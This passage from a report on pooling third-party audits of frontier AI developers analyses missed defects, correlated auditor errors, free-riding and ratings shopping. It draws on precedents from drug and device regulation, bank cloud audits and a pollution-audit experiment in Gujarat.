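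| 3 | 6.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12.3% | 22.0% |

The catch rate q covers only defects outside the blind spot. An auditor that catches 60% of all defects despite a 20% blind spot must catch 75% of the visible ones, and two such auditors would together miss 25% of all defects. An auditor that quotes a catch rate should state which defects the rate covers.

With two audits and a 20% blind spot, halving the blind spot lowers the miss rate slightly more than adding a third audit of the same kind. No number of similar audits can bring the miss rate below 20%. Sponsors who can afford a second audit should look for a team that works differently, such as one that examines the model's weights if the first team queried the model through an API. If the blind spot exists because the developer withholds information, changing auditors will not remove it, and sponsors should bargain for access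 before paying for more auditors.

How sponsors combine the auditors' findings also matters. Three independent auditors who each find 60% of defects will together miss 6.4% if the report includes every finding. If it includes only findings that at least two of them make, it will miss 35.2%. Publishing every finding produces more false alarms, but the developer can answer those in the report.

### Independent work, shared mistakes

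Software engineers have studied a similar problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do, using 27 versions of one program that students at two universities wrote from the same specification without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

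The individual programs were extremely reliable, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that, if failures were independent, two or more versions should have failed on the same input about 127 times, but they did so 1,255 times. Supporters of N-version programming objected that better development practice could restore independence.

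Four decades later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the initial screening. On 429 inputs, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with the 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared across different agents and programming languages. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

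An ambiguous audit standard can mislead auditors at different firms, just as an ambiguous specification can mislead programmers. Even with a clear standard, auditors' misses are not independent if some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose that auditors catch 90% of easy defects and 30% of hard ones, and that there are equal numbers of each. Each auditor catches 60% of defects on average, but two auditors would both miss 25%, rather than the 16% expected if their misses were independent, even though either could catch any given defect.

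Redundancy still helped in the 2026 experiment. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. More than half of the average for single programs came from one version with 10,469 failures, and voting removed that outlier. Voting did little to reduce shared mistakes. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times. For audits, this suggests that a second team protects well against an incompetent first team but poorly against a mistake that competent teams commonly make.

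Greater variety among the versions can reduce the overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Majority voting among three or five programs improved reliability only 43% or 44% as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% as much when the same model had written all of them. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Two audit firms that use the same AI model to read a developer's code or logs may therefore be less independent than they look.

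None of these experiments gives a value of c for audits, because programs fail on particular inputs, while auditors overlook a document, trust a statement or don't think of a test. But the programmers in the original experiment worked more independently than auditors who attend the same conferences and follow the same standard, so sponsors have no good reason to assume that c is zero.

### Leaving the checking to others

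Once customers share findings, each has a reason to let somebody else pay for the audit. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a system whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. Each person bears the full cost of their own effort but considers only their own benefit. If reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. The total effort is less than would be best for the group.

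The deployers in the earlier example could end up in this position. Suppose an undetected defect would cost each of them $1 million, an audit costs $200,000, and each audit has a 30% chance of finding the defect if the previous ones missed it. Every deployer sees every report. The first audit is worth $300,000 to a single deployer, the second $210,000 and the third $147,000, so no deployer pays for a third. Each audit is worth ten times as much to the ten deployers together, so they should buy eight. If they stop at two, they miss the defect 49% of the time instead of about 6%.

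Sponsors can avoid this by agreeing on their contributions before the audit and charging later readers a fee. Varian shows that when people act in turn, the first may contribute nothing so that the second bears the cost. Reliability is then no higher than when both choose at once. Deployers could remove the advantage of moving first by making their pledges at the same time, with the pledges binding only if enough deployers join.

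Sponsors may divide the work instead of duplicating it, with one team checking the model's behaviour, another the security of its weights and a third the developer's internal use. A serious defect can then get past whichever team does the poorest job. Varian calls this the weakest-link case, in which the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability. An audit split among several sponsors therefore needs a minimum standard for each part.

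In Varian's model, when total effort matters, the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply should face a fine equal to the losses that failure imposes on the others. In frontier AI, that party will often be the developer, which already has the access that auditors must negotiate for. In the weakest-link case, Varian finds that a negligence rule, under which parties pay only if they fell below a set standard of care, works better than strict liability.

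Auditors can also free-ride on one another. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that this can make a system less reliable when redundant people are added to it. For example, if one auditor working alone would catch 60% of defects, but two auditors who know they are checking the same thing ease off until each catches less than about 37%, the two together will catch fewer defects than the one would alone. Sponsors could keep the auditors' identities and findings from each other until both have submitted their reports.

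### Finding a fault and reporting it

An auditor who discovers a defect may not report it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of a financial audit as the market's estimate of the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The 60% in the missed-defect model could therefore represent an auditor who finds 80% of defects and reports 75% of those found. Giving the auditor more access would raise only the share of defects found.

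*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out DeAngelo's explanation of why auditors stay silent. The explanation starts with the cost of getting to know a client. Auditors bid below cost for the first year and recover the loss from later fees, so an auditor loses money if the client dismisses it early, which gives the client leverage. An auditor with many other clients has more to lose if a cover-up comes to light, and those clients serve as a kind of collateral for its honesty. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent.

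Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated the learning curve the argument relies on, and found the link between a firm's size and its ability to discover breaches vague. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter*, looked for the expected leniency in 499 local offices of the five largest US accounting firms. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive if it was large relative to the office's other clients. The researchers reasoned that a failed audit of a large client would do more damage to the auditor's reputation and legal position. Francis held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, and he sent the study to US regulators who were considering limits on auditors' consulting work. The result still casts doubt on the idea that dependence on fees always softens an audit.

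Frontier AI auditors would have unusually few clients. Reynolds and Francis report that no client accounted for as much as 0.2% of a large accounting firm's audited sales, though the average client accounted for around 8% within a local office. An Australian standard they cite suggests that no client should provide more than 15% of an office's fees. An auditor whose income came entirely from frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to meet that limit, and there may not be that many developers willing to host a deep audit. Deployers could protect the auditor's fee by paying it themselves, but the developer could still threaten to refuse access next time.

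### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A single shared auditor might also prefer to publish very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, finds that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

As a simplified example, suppose that products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and that buyers assume an uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier passes every product and announces only that it passed, certified products sell for their average value of $50, so every seller will pay a fee of almost $50. If the certifier instead announced each product's exact value, a seller with a $20 product would pay at most $20. The certifier's best single fee would still be $50, but only half the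 sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn half as much.

The result depends on quality being fixed in advance. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when sellers choose how much to invest in quality, a certifier must reveal something to give them a reason to invest. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier then raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. AI developers decide how much to spend on safety, so this later model fits them better. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, however, note in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers that issue pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential.

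Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. That would be a reason to have several rival AI auditors, but the developer being audited can exploit the choice between them.

### Shopping for a favourable report

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this choice for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely an investment is to default. Each agency receives an imperfect private signal about whether the investment is good or bad. It shows its proposed rating to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors allow for the agency's conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. An agency that overrates a bad investment earns a fee now but may lose its reputation later.

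Under a wide range of conditions, two competing rating agencies produce a less efficient market than a monopoly. Two ratings could give investors more information, but the second agency also gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating to publish. Agencies inflate ratings more when many investors are trusting, when the agencies are less likely to be caught, and when the issuer is an important client.

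Ratings shopping can mislead buyers even when every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that each agency's estimate is unbiased. The estimates differ more for complex assets than for simple ones, so the issuer of a complex asset gains more by disclosing only the highest. More competition among agencies increases the upward bias in disclosed ratings. Frontier models are hard to assess, so honest evaluators might well disagree about them enough to make shopping worthwhile for developers.

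In the missed-defect model, extra audits protect deployers if they see every report, but make them worse off if the developer chooses which reports to publish. If two independent audits each catch a defect 60% of the time, deployers who see both reports will miss it 16% of the time. If the developer sees the reports first and releases only one, it can show a clean report whenever at least one auditor missed the defect, which happens 64% of the time. With four audits to choose from, this rises to 87%.

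Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating and that every rating be published automatically. Both rules are necessary because paying in advance removes the agency's incentive to inflate ratings but leaves the issuer free to shop for a favorable one. Advance payment may also weaken the agency's incentive to work carefully, so they also recommend oversight of its methods. An AI scheme could guard against shopping by recording every audit in a public register when it begins, so that readers would notice a missing report.

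Another remedy is to have the users of ratings commission them. Skreta and Veldkamp find that this reduces the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse. Audits of a developer commissioned by deployers would face a similar risk if others could read the findings without paying.

### Where data would change the answer

The saving on audit costs is the most robust result, because when ten or more customers would each have paid for an audit, sharing is cheaper unless most of them have to repeat the work. Scheme managers could check this fairly easily by recording how many sponsors cancelled their own audits and how long those sponsors spent on the shared report.

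Much more depends on how quickly the catch rate rises with spending. In the example, a shared audit with the same total cost as ten separate ones might miss 3.6% of defects or 40%, and the model cannot show which figure is closer. Researchers could measure how the catch rate changes by planting defects and giving comparable teams different amounts of time and access. They would need to record what each team found separately from what it reported, because failing to find a defect and failing to report one have different remedies.

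The common blind spot is equally important and harder to measure, because comparing ordinary audit reports will not reveal it. Suppose two teams each find 60 defects, and 36 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently, a standard estimate of the total is 60 × 60 ÷ 36, or 100 defects, so they have missed 16. If there are another 25 defects in a shared blind spot, the two lists look exactly the same. Only planted faults, an auditor who works differently, or a later accident can reveal those 25.

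## Programme records: regulators and banks relying on shared inspections

Drug regulators, medical device regulators and banks have used shared inspections long enough to have records of how often one check replaced another. The European Union and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories. Medical device regulators in five countries use a single audit by a private firm, and European banks jointly audit their cloud providers. Banks are the closest match for AI deployers because both are large groups of customers that depend on a few powerful technology suppliers.

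### The agreement that failed

The EU and the US first agreed to recognise each other's drug-factory inspections in 1998. The FDA hoped for benefits including fewer foreign inspections, less sampling of imports and faster approvals (Federal Register, 1998). It had three years to assess the regulators of the 15 countries then in the EU. According to GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), the FDA estimated that the transition and the first year of operation would cost about $10 million, including about 125 full-time staff. GAO also found that the FDA had not decided how to apply the agreed criteria and could only roughly estimate what it had already spent, because it did not track staff time.

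*End of TTIP?* recounts that, after several joint inspections, the FDA proposed limiting the agreement to some member states and the EU refused. The EU's own market for medicines relies on every member state accepting the others' inspections, so a partial agreement would have cast doubt on the inspectorates left out. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) adds that the two sides disagreed about protecting trade secrets. The competence of national regulators became a bigger issue when ten more countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU in 2004. The drug part of the 1998 agreement never fully took effect.

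### How the FDA tested its partners

Negotiators revived the agreement after a 2012 US law let the FDA recognise foreign inspections and share certain trade secrets with other governments. This time the FDA began by observing the audits in which EU countries check one another's inspectorates. It started in 2014 and had observed 12 audits by the end of 2016, five of them in Eastern Europe.

The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) describes a two-stage assessment of each national authority. FDA staff first observed an EU audit of the authority, which included watching the authority's inspectors at work in a factory. The FDA then did its own review of the country's laws, conflict-of-interest policies, operating procedures, inventory of factories, inspectors' training records and a sample of their reports. To be judged "capable", an authority needed trained inspectors, adequate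 resources and the power to act against a bad manufacturer, but its procedures did not have to be identical to the FDA's.

The EU had only the FDA to assess and finished in mid-2017, while the FDA had 28 authorities to assess. The agreement took effect on 1 November 2017 with eight European authorities, the minimum it required, and the FDA added the others as it finished each assessment. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) gives the dates. The FDA recognised Germany only in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July 2019. The EU had insisted that the agreement would lapse if any country was still unrecognised on 15 July.

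This compromise solved the problem that had caused the 1998 agreement to fail. The FDA could start with the inspectorates it trusted, while the EU had a guarantee that the partial arrangement would not become permanent. National AI institutes differ widely in staff and experience, so a network of them would face the same problem.

Recognition also did not carry over from one field to another. The FDA had to assess the European regulators of animal medicines separately, and did not finish until May 2026. An AI institute that has shown it can test for cyberattack skills might likewise have to show separately that it can test for biological risks.

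### Inspectorates that audit one another

The audits the FDA observed are part of the EU's Joint Audit Programme, which dates from the early 2000s and is meant to keep national inspectorates equivalent. *Who inspects the Inspectors?* describes the auditors as senior inspectors from other countries' authorities who have had extra training. An inspectorate first scores itself against a checklist, and the visiting team then makes its own assessment on site, according to HMA, the network of European medicines agency heads that owns the programme. The checklist has 78 indicators, according to AGES, Austria's health and food safety agency. After the visit, a committee of inspectors follows up on the inspectorate's corrective actions.

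The programme carried out 15 on-site audits in 2024, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA Annual Report of the GMDP IWG 2024*, and nine in 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). It covers 30 countries, some with more than one authority, so at these rates an inspectorate would wait at least two or three years between visits.

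Most of the 78 indicators come from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspectorates with 54 members by its 2022 report. PIC/S writes common standards, trains inspectors and reassesses its members through its own programme. *PIC/S and European Medicines Agencies agree on Audit Cooperation* reports that the two programmes treat each other's audits as equivalent and take turns auditing. The EU, PIC/S and the EU's recognition partners also share audit schedules and outcomes, according to EMA's *Joint Audit Programme*. The regulators therefore share audits of their own inspectors as well as inspections.

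These peer audits can reveal an inspectorate that is short of staff, poorly trained or too close to its industry. They are less suited to finding problems that both sides miss, because auditors and auditees share standards and training. An observer in a factory might notice a fault that the inspector misses, which would be valuable evidence. The EMA's annual report gives the number of audits but not what the observers saw.

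### What each side accepts

*Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) sets out the agreement's terms. Each side must rely on the factual findings in the other's inspection documents for factories in the issuing authority's territory. A side may refuse a document in specific circumstances, such as when the report is inconsistent or defects have turned up in the product, but it must give its reasons. An authority must send a report within 30 days of a request.

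Under the EU-US mutual recognition agreement, regulators share evidence more than verdicts, so the FDA and a European authority can read the same report and take different action. A European statement of non-compliance bars the factory's products from sale in the EU, whereas an FDA warning letter only advises the company of its violations. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) compares 11 recognition agreements on medicines and finds that only the EU-US agreement is based on the reports. The other ten are based mainly on exchanging certificates, with reports available on request. The EU-US version would better suit deployers that use the same AI model for different purposes.

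Each side may still inspect any factory in the other's territory after giving notice, though such visits are supposed to be exceptional. If one side wants a new inspection, it first asks the local authority to do it, and does the inspection itself if the authority declines. Each side can suspend its recognition of an authority that no longer meets the criteria.

The agreement excludes human blood, plasma and tissues, and does not yet include vaccines, plasma-derived medicines, gene and cell therapies or drugs still in clinical trials. Joint work on recognising pre-approval inspections was put on hold in 2021, according to *Despite MRA*. However, the FDA does use partners' routine inspection reports to decide whether it needs a pre-approval visit. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) lists other reasons for the FDA to inspect a site itself, such as a tip from a confidential informant, a high likelihood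 of litigation, or a European inspection with a different scope. Sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste are drugs in the US but cosmetics in Europe, so there may be no European drug inspection to rely on.

Since July 2019, European importers have also been able to skip retesting batches of medicine made in the US if the manufacturer has tested them there and certifies the results.

### Inspections avoided

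By December 2019, the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing European reports, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), an article by the FDA official responsible for the agency's international work. European authorities had also done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs. Those 43 inspections moved work from one agency to another, which probably saved travel but did not remove the need for the inspections.

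Several reports give conflicting later figures. The trade press, including RAPS's *FDA reports on drug quality oversight trends* and *FDA's drug quality report*, repeats the FDA's annual counts. For the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 61 inspections by partners, while its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 392 routine ones.

| US fiscal year | Partner inspections used by the FDA | Origin |
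|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 100, or 109 | GAO; RAPS |
| 2020 | More than 160 | GAO |
| 2022 | 44, or 144 | RAPS; *Despite MRA* |
| 2023 | 187, 190, or almost 200 | *Despite MRA*; RAPS; GAO |
| 2024 | 198 | RAPS |
| 2025 | 61, or 392 | FDA, quality report; FDA, annual report |

The two figures for 2022 seem to differ because of a misprint in one of the articles. The gap for 2025 is harder to explain. The higher count includes animal drugs and biological products that the lower one leaves out, but that seems unlikely to account for a sixfold difference, and neither report mentions the other's figure. Depending on which count is right, use of partner inspections either fell by two-thirds in a year or roughly doubled. To demonstrate savings from an AI audit scheme, the people running it would have to define what qualifies as a replaced audit before they started counting.

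FDA inspection counts give some independent evidence that European inspections replaced American ones. GAO reports that FDA inspections in Germany fell 71%, from 69 in 2019 to 20 in 2023. Inspections across all foreign countries fell 36%, while those in Switzerland, whose own agreement with the FDA took effect only in 2023, rose from 29 to 37. The pandemic and staff shortages affected all of these figures, and the German and Swiss counts are small, but the pattern is consistent with the agreement working. RAPS also reports that the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019 because of the agreement.

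The FDA intended to spend the time it saved on riskier factories elsewhere, but its inspections in India fell from 305 in 2019 to 212 in 2023, and those in China fell from 167 to 90. Investigators were leaving faster than the FDA could replace them, and vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. By 2024 the FDA was inspecting 34% of its listed sites in India and 28% of those in China each year, compared with 24% in the US, which is more consistent with its original aim. The agreement may have kept inspections from falling further, but nobody has estimated what the FDA would have done without it.

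Sharing has helped least in the places that are hardest to inspect. In March 2020, the FDA began using European inspections of factories in countries such as India and China. It used about 30 of these reports in place of its own visits in 2021 and fewer than five in 2023, because European inspectors were travelling less. The FDA's annual report for 2025 lists none for India or China. The EU began to rely on FDA inspections outside the US only in October 2025, and does so case by case. Each regulator had hoped to save on the same expensive trips, but one has to make the trip before the other can use its report.

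Members of EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, reported fewer foreign inspections in its survey for 2025, and EFPIA called this a positive sign for reliance. Citeline's *Global Pilot Reduces Drug Manufacturing Inspections With Hybrid Approach* describes another way to reduce inspections, in which several regulators inspect a factory together, some on site and some remotely.

### Whether inspectors miss more

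Researchers can use records of this kind to measure duplication, coverage and, if agencies log the dates, speed. The records contain almost nothing about missed defects, because when a factory with a hidden fault passes one inspection instead of two, the statistics show only that an inspection was saved.

The FDA describes an inspection as a snapshot in time and accepts that each inspector will make a different set of observations, which may or may not overlap. If so, the second inspection that the agreement removes would sometimes have found something new. The agencies already hold some of the data needed to estimate how often. Before 2017 the FDA and European authorities sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, and during recent unannounced visits in India, FDA investigators twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there. Comparing the findings in such pairs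 of reports would show what each inspector found that the other missed, although both could have missed the same problems.

The published outcomes don't show how the severity of the FDA's findings compares with that of its partners' findings. The FDA's quality report combines 1,248 of its own inspections with 61 by partners and finds that 18% of the total warranted regulatory action, but it breaks the results down only by region, not by inspectorate. Even a breakdown by inspectorate would allow a fair comparison only if both sides had visited similar factories. Neither the FDA's reports nor the EMA's give the number of times one side has refused the other's findings, which would at least reveal known failures. Other failures are discovered only after patients have taken the drug, as with the contamination of valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine.

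At the FDA's request, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined recognition agreements around the world. The committee reported in *To Improve Public Health, Medicine Regulators Worldwide Should Collaborate* (2019) that most agreements do not call for any evaluation of their effect on public health and that data on their successes and problems are lacking. Abdoo agreed that the FDA needed more than operational counts. Two decades after the first agreement, the case for its safety still depends on the quality of the partners' procedures.

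### One audit for five device regulators

Unlike the drug agreement, the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) uses private firms as inspectors. An approved firm, called an auditing organisation, audits a manufacturer's quality management system once against the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). Each regulator then decides how to use the report. The FDA accepts it in place of a routine inspection but still does its own inspections when it suspects a specific problem.

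The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditing organisation, so the auditor has a commercial reason to please the company. The programme limits this in two ways. The first is that auditors grade findings with a points system instead of a general impression of seriousness. A failure that affects the device only indirectly, such as poor control of documents, starts at 1 point, and one that directly affects design or production starts at 3. The auditor adds a point if the failure also turned up at a recent audit, another if the company has no documented procedure for the task, and another if the company released a defective device, up to a maximum grade of 5.

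For example, a company that has repeatedly failed to validate a production process would receive a 4, or a 5 if defective devices had left the factory. Two auditors who agree on the facts should therefore reach the same grade, which makes it easier for five regulators to use one report. The auditors may still disagree about the facts, and a fault that an auditor overlooks does not affect the grade.

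An auditing organisation must alert the regulators within five working days if it gives a single grade 5 or more than two grade 4s, or if it finds fraud or a threat to public health. Rx-360's 2010 contract imposed no comparable duty, and a similar rule would fill that gap in an AI scheme.

The regulators also check each auditing organisation by assessing its offices and procedures and watching its auditors at work. The original plan called for one witnessed audit before recognition, but the regulators raised this to three, according to *FDA Status Report Medical Devices Single Audit Programme*. The same article describes a procedure for complaints, feedback and differences of opinion. As with the drug inspectorates, recognition depends mainly on how auditors work, and no regulator has reported planting faults to see how many the auditors find.

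Manufacturers were slow to join. Halfway through a three-year pilot, 45 had signed up against a target of 330, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. At a meeting that summer, participants raised 15 areas of concern, which the organisers broke down into 46 tasks, according to RAPS's *Medical device audit program needs more industry*. When the permanent programme started in early 2017, it had 229 sites. By the third quarter of 2022 it had 6,459, and auditors had submitted 16,612 audits (Abdoo, 2022, *Remarks by Associate Commissioner Mark Abdoo at the MDSAP Forum*).

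Abdoo credited much of this growth to Canada, which from 2019 required the audit for manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices. Canada is a fairly small market, but a company that paid for the audit to sell there could also use it in four other countries at little extra cost. By 2022, 42% of the participating sites were in the US. Few companies had joined before Canada made the audit compulsory, even though all five regulators accepted the same report. A single government that required audits of frontier developers might have a similar effect if others were ready to use the results.

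The programme's savings are less clear than its growth. Abdoo listed fewer disruptions, more predictable schedules and less time spent answering several sets of findings, but gave no figures. The benefit should be greatest for companies that sell in all five countries. A company that sells only in the US has much less to gain, because it would pay for an audit every year instead of having occasional free FDA inspections.

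Auditors may also have seen less than the number of audits suggests. Between March 2020 and November 2022, 62% of audits were at least partly remote. FDA officials told GAO that in FDA's own remote evaluations the company controls the camera, so investigators see only what the company shows them. An AI evaluator working through an API is similarly limited to what the developer makes available.

### Pooled audits of cloud providers

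European banks keep critical systems on computers owned by a few companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A bank remains fully responsible for services it outsources, but on its own it has little power to inspect such a large provider. Some banks and insurers have therefore formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, whose members have jointly audited providers including Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. Rx-360's sponsors hire an outside firm, but this group's auditors come from its members' own audit departments, so they work for institutions that depend on the provider.

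The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, gives these audits a firm legal basis. When a bank buys a technology service for a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisors unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If using these rights would affect the provider's other customers, the bank and the provider may agree on another form of assurance.

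The detailed rules under the Act allow a bank to use four kinds of evidence, which differ in how far the bank can rely on them.

| Evidence | What the bank may take from it |
|---|---|
| Its own audit, or one by a firm it appoints | Counts as the bank's exercise of its audit rights |
| A pooled audit or pooled security test with other customers | Also counts, where appropriate for the service |
| A third-party certificate | Usable under conditions, but never the only evidence over time |
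| An audit report supplied by the provider | The same limits as a certificate |

A bank that uses a certificate or the provider's report must confirm that the document is up to date and covers the systems and controls the bank depends on, and that the auditor is competent and tested whether the controls work in practice. The bank must also have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope in future and keep its right to audit the provider, alone or with others. Like the European Medicines Agency's guidance on drug ingredients, these rules give more weight to an audit whose scope the customers helped to set.

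Banks can pool their audits of cloud providers because the law requires them to obtain audit rights, so a provider that wants their business has to grant those rights. The provider then has a reason to favor pooling, since it means hosting fewer visits. Most AI deployers lack this leverage, and those outside finance would have to negotiate for access before they could pool audits. The Act defines technology services broadly enough that it probably covers a frontier model that a bank uses through an API for a critical function. European banks could therefore be the first deployers able to demand a joint audit of an AI developer.

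Such an audit would be narrow, because the bank's rights concern the service it buys and its own operational risks, such as outages, data leaks and dependence on subcontractors. Like other audits that customers commission, it would largely leave out the developer's internal models and the risks to bystanders. The Act gives European financial supervisors direct oversight of providers they designate as critical, but the purpose of that oversight is to protect the stability of the financial system.

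Pooled cloud audits also leave less of a public record than factory inspections. The group does not publish its reports, and there is no equivalent of the FDA's annual counts, so outsiders cannot calculate how many separate audits the pooled ones replaced. As with Rx-360's licences, part of any saving is probably hypothetical, because many banks would never have audited a cloud provider on their own.

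### A common standard and a tested partner

Regulators relied on another party's inspections only after agreeing on what an inspection should cover and watching that party do one. The FDA once received a three-page inspection report with few details from a regulator outside its recognition agreements, and could not use it. The FDA says reports from such regulators take a lot of work because it must assess each one individually. The 20 years between the first EU-US agreement and full recognition were spent largely on making this case-by-case work unnecessary.

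National AI institutes have begun to test models together, so far mainly to compare methods. In November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes led the first joint exercise of an international network of AI institutes. Members tested Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given. In 2025 the network extended this work to safety in ten languages and to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Running the same test in several places can reveal where small choices, such as a model's settings or the wording of a prompt, change the result, which institutes need to know before they can rely on one another's figures.

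The British and American AI safety institutes have tested some unreleased models together, including versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. These tests resemble joint inspections, in which each side sees how the other works.

None of this obliges one institute to accept another's results, and AI has no counterpart to the 78 indicators or to the visits by senior inspectors from other countries. The exercises also examine models, whereas a drug inspectorate examines the manufacturer. An institute could move towards recognition without a treaty by inviting a foreign counterpart to observe a complete evaluation, including the negotiations over access and the developer's requests for changes to the report. The FDA spent three years on this kind of observation before it recognised its first European partner.

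## Controlled experiments on auditors

Regulators can count the inspections they share, but they rarely learn what those inspections missed. Experimenters can measure what auditors miss by checking the facts separately or planting faults themselves. Economists used independent measurements to test pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. AI researchers have planted faults in models to see what auditors with different access could find.

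### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit from a private firm. An audit team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required team members to have technical degrees, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

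*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while the sampling and laboratory work needed at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

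The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed audit system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
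- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool of research money, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges never audited plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

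Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

### False reports and pollution

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Most of their readings fell just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. When the colleges took their own samples, 59% of the readings exceeded the limit.

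| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as compliant, all eight pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though it did not end them.

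About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. The decline came mainly from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

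The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% when it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants responded to accurate audits where they expected the regulator to act on the results. More honest reports on AI developers might similarly have little effect on safety if no customer, insurer or government acts on the bad ones.

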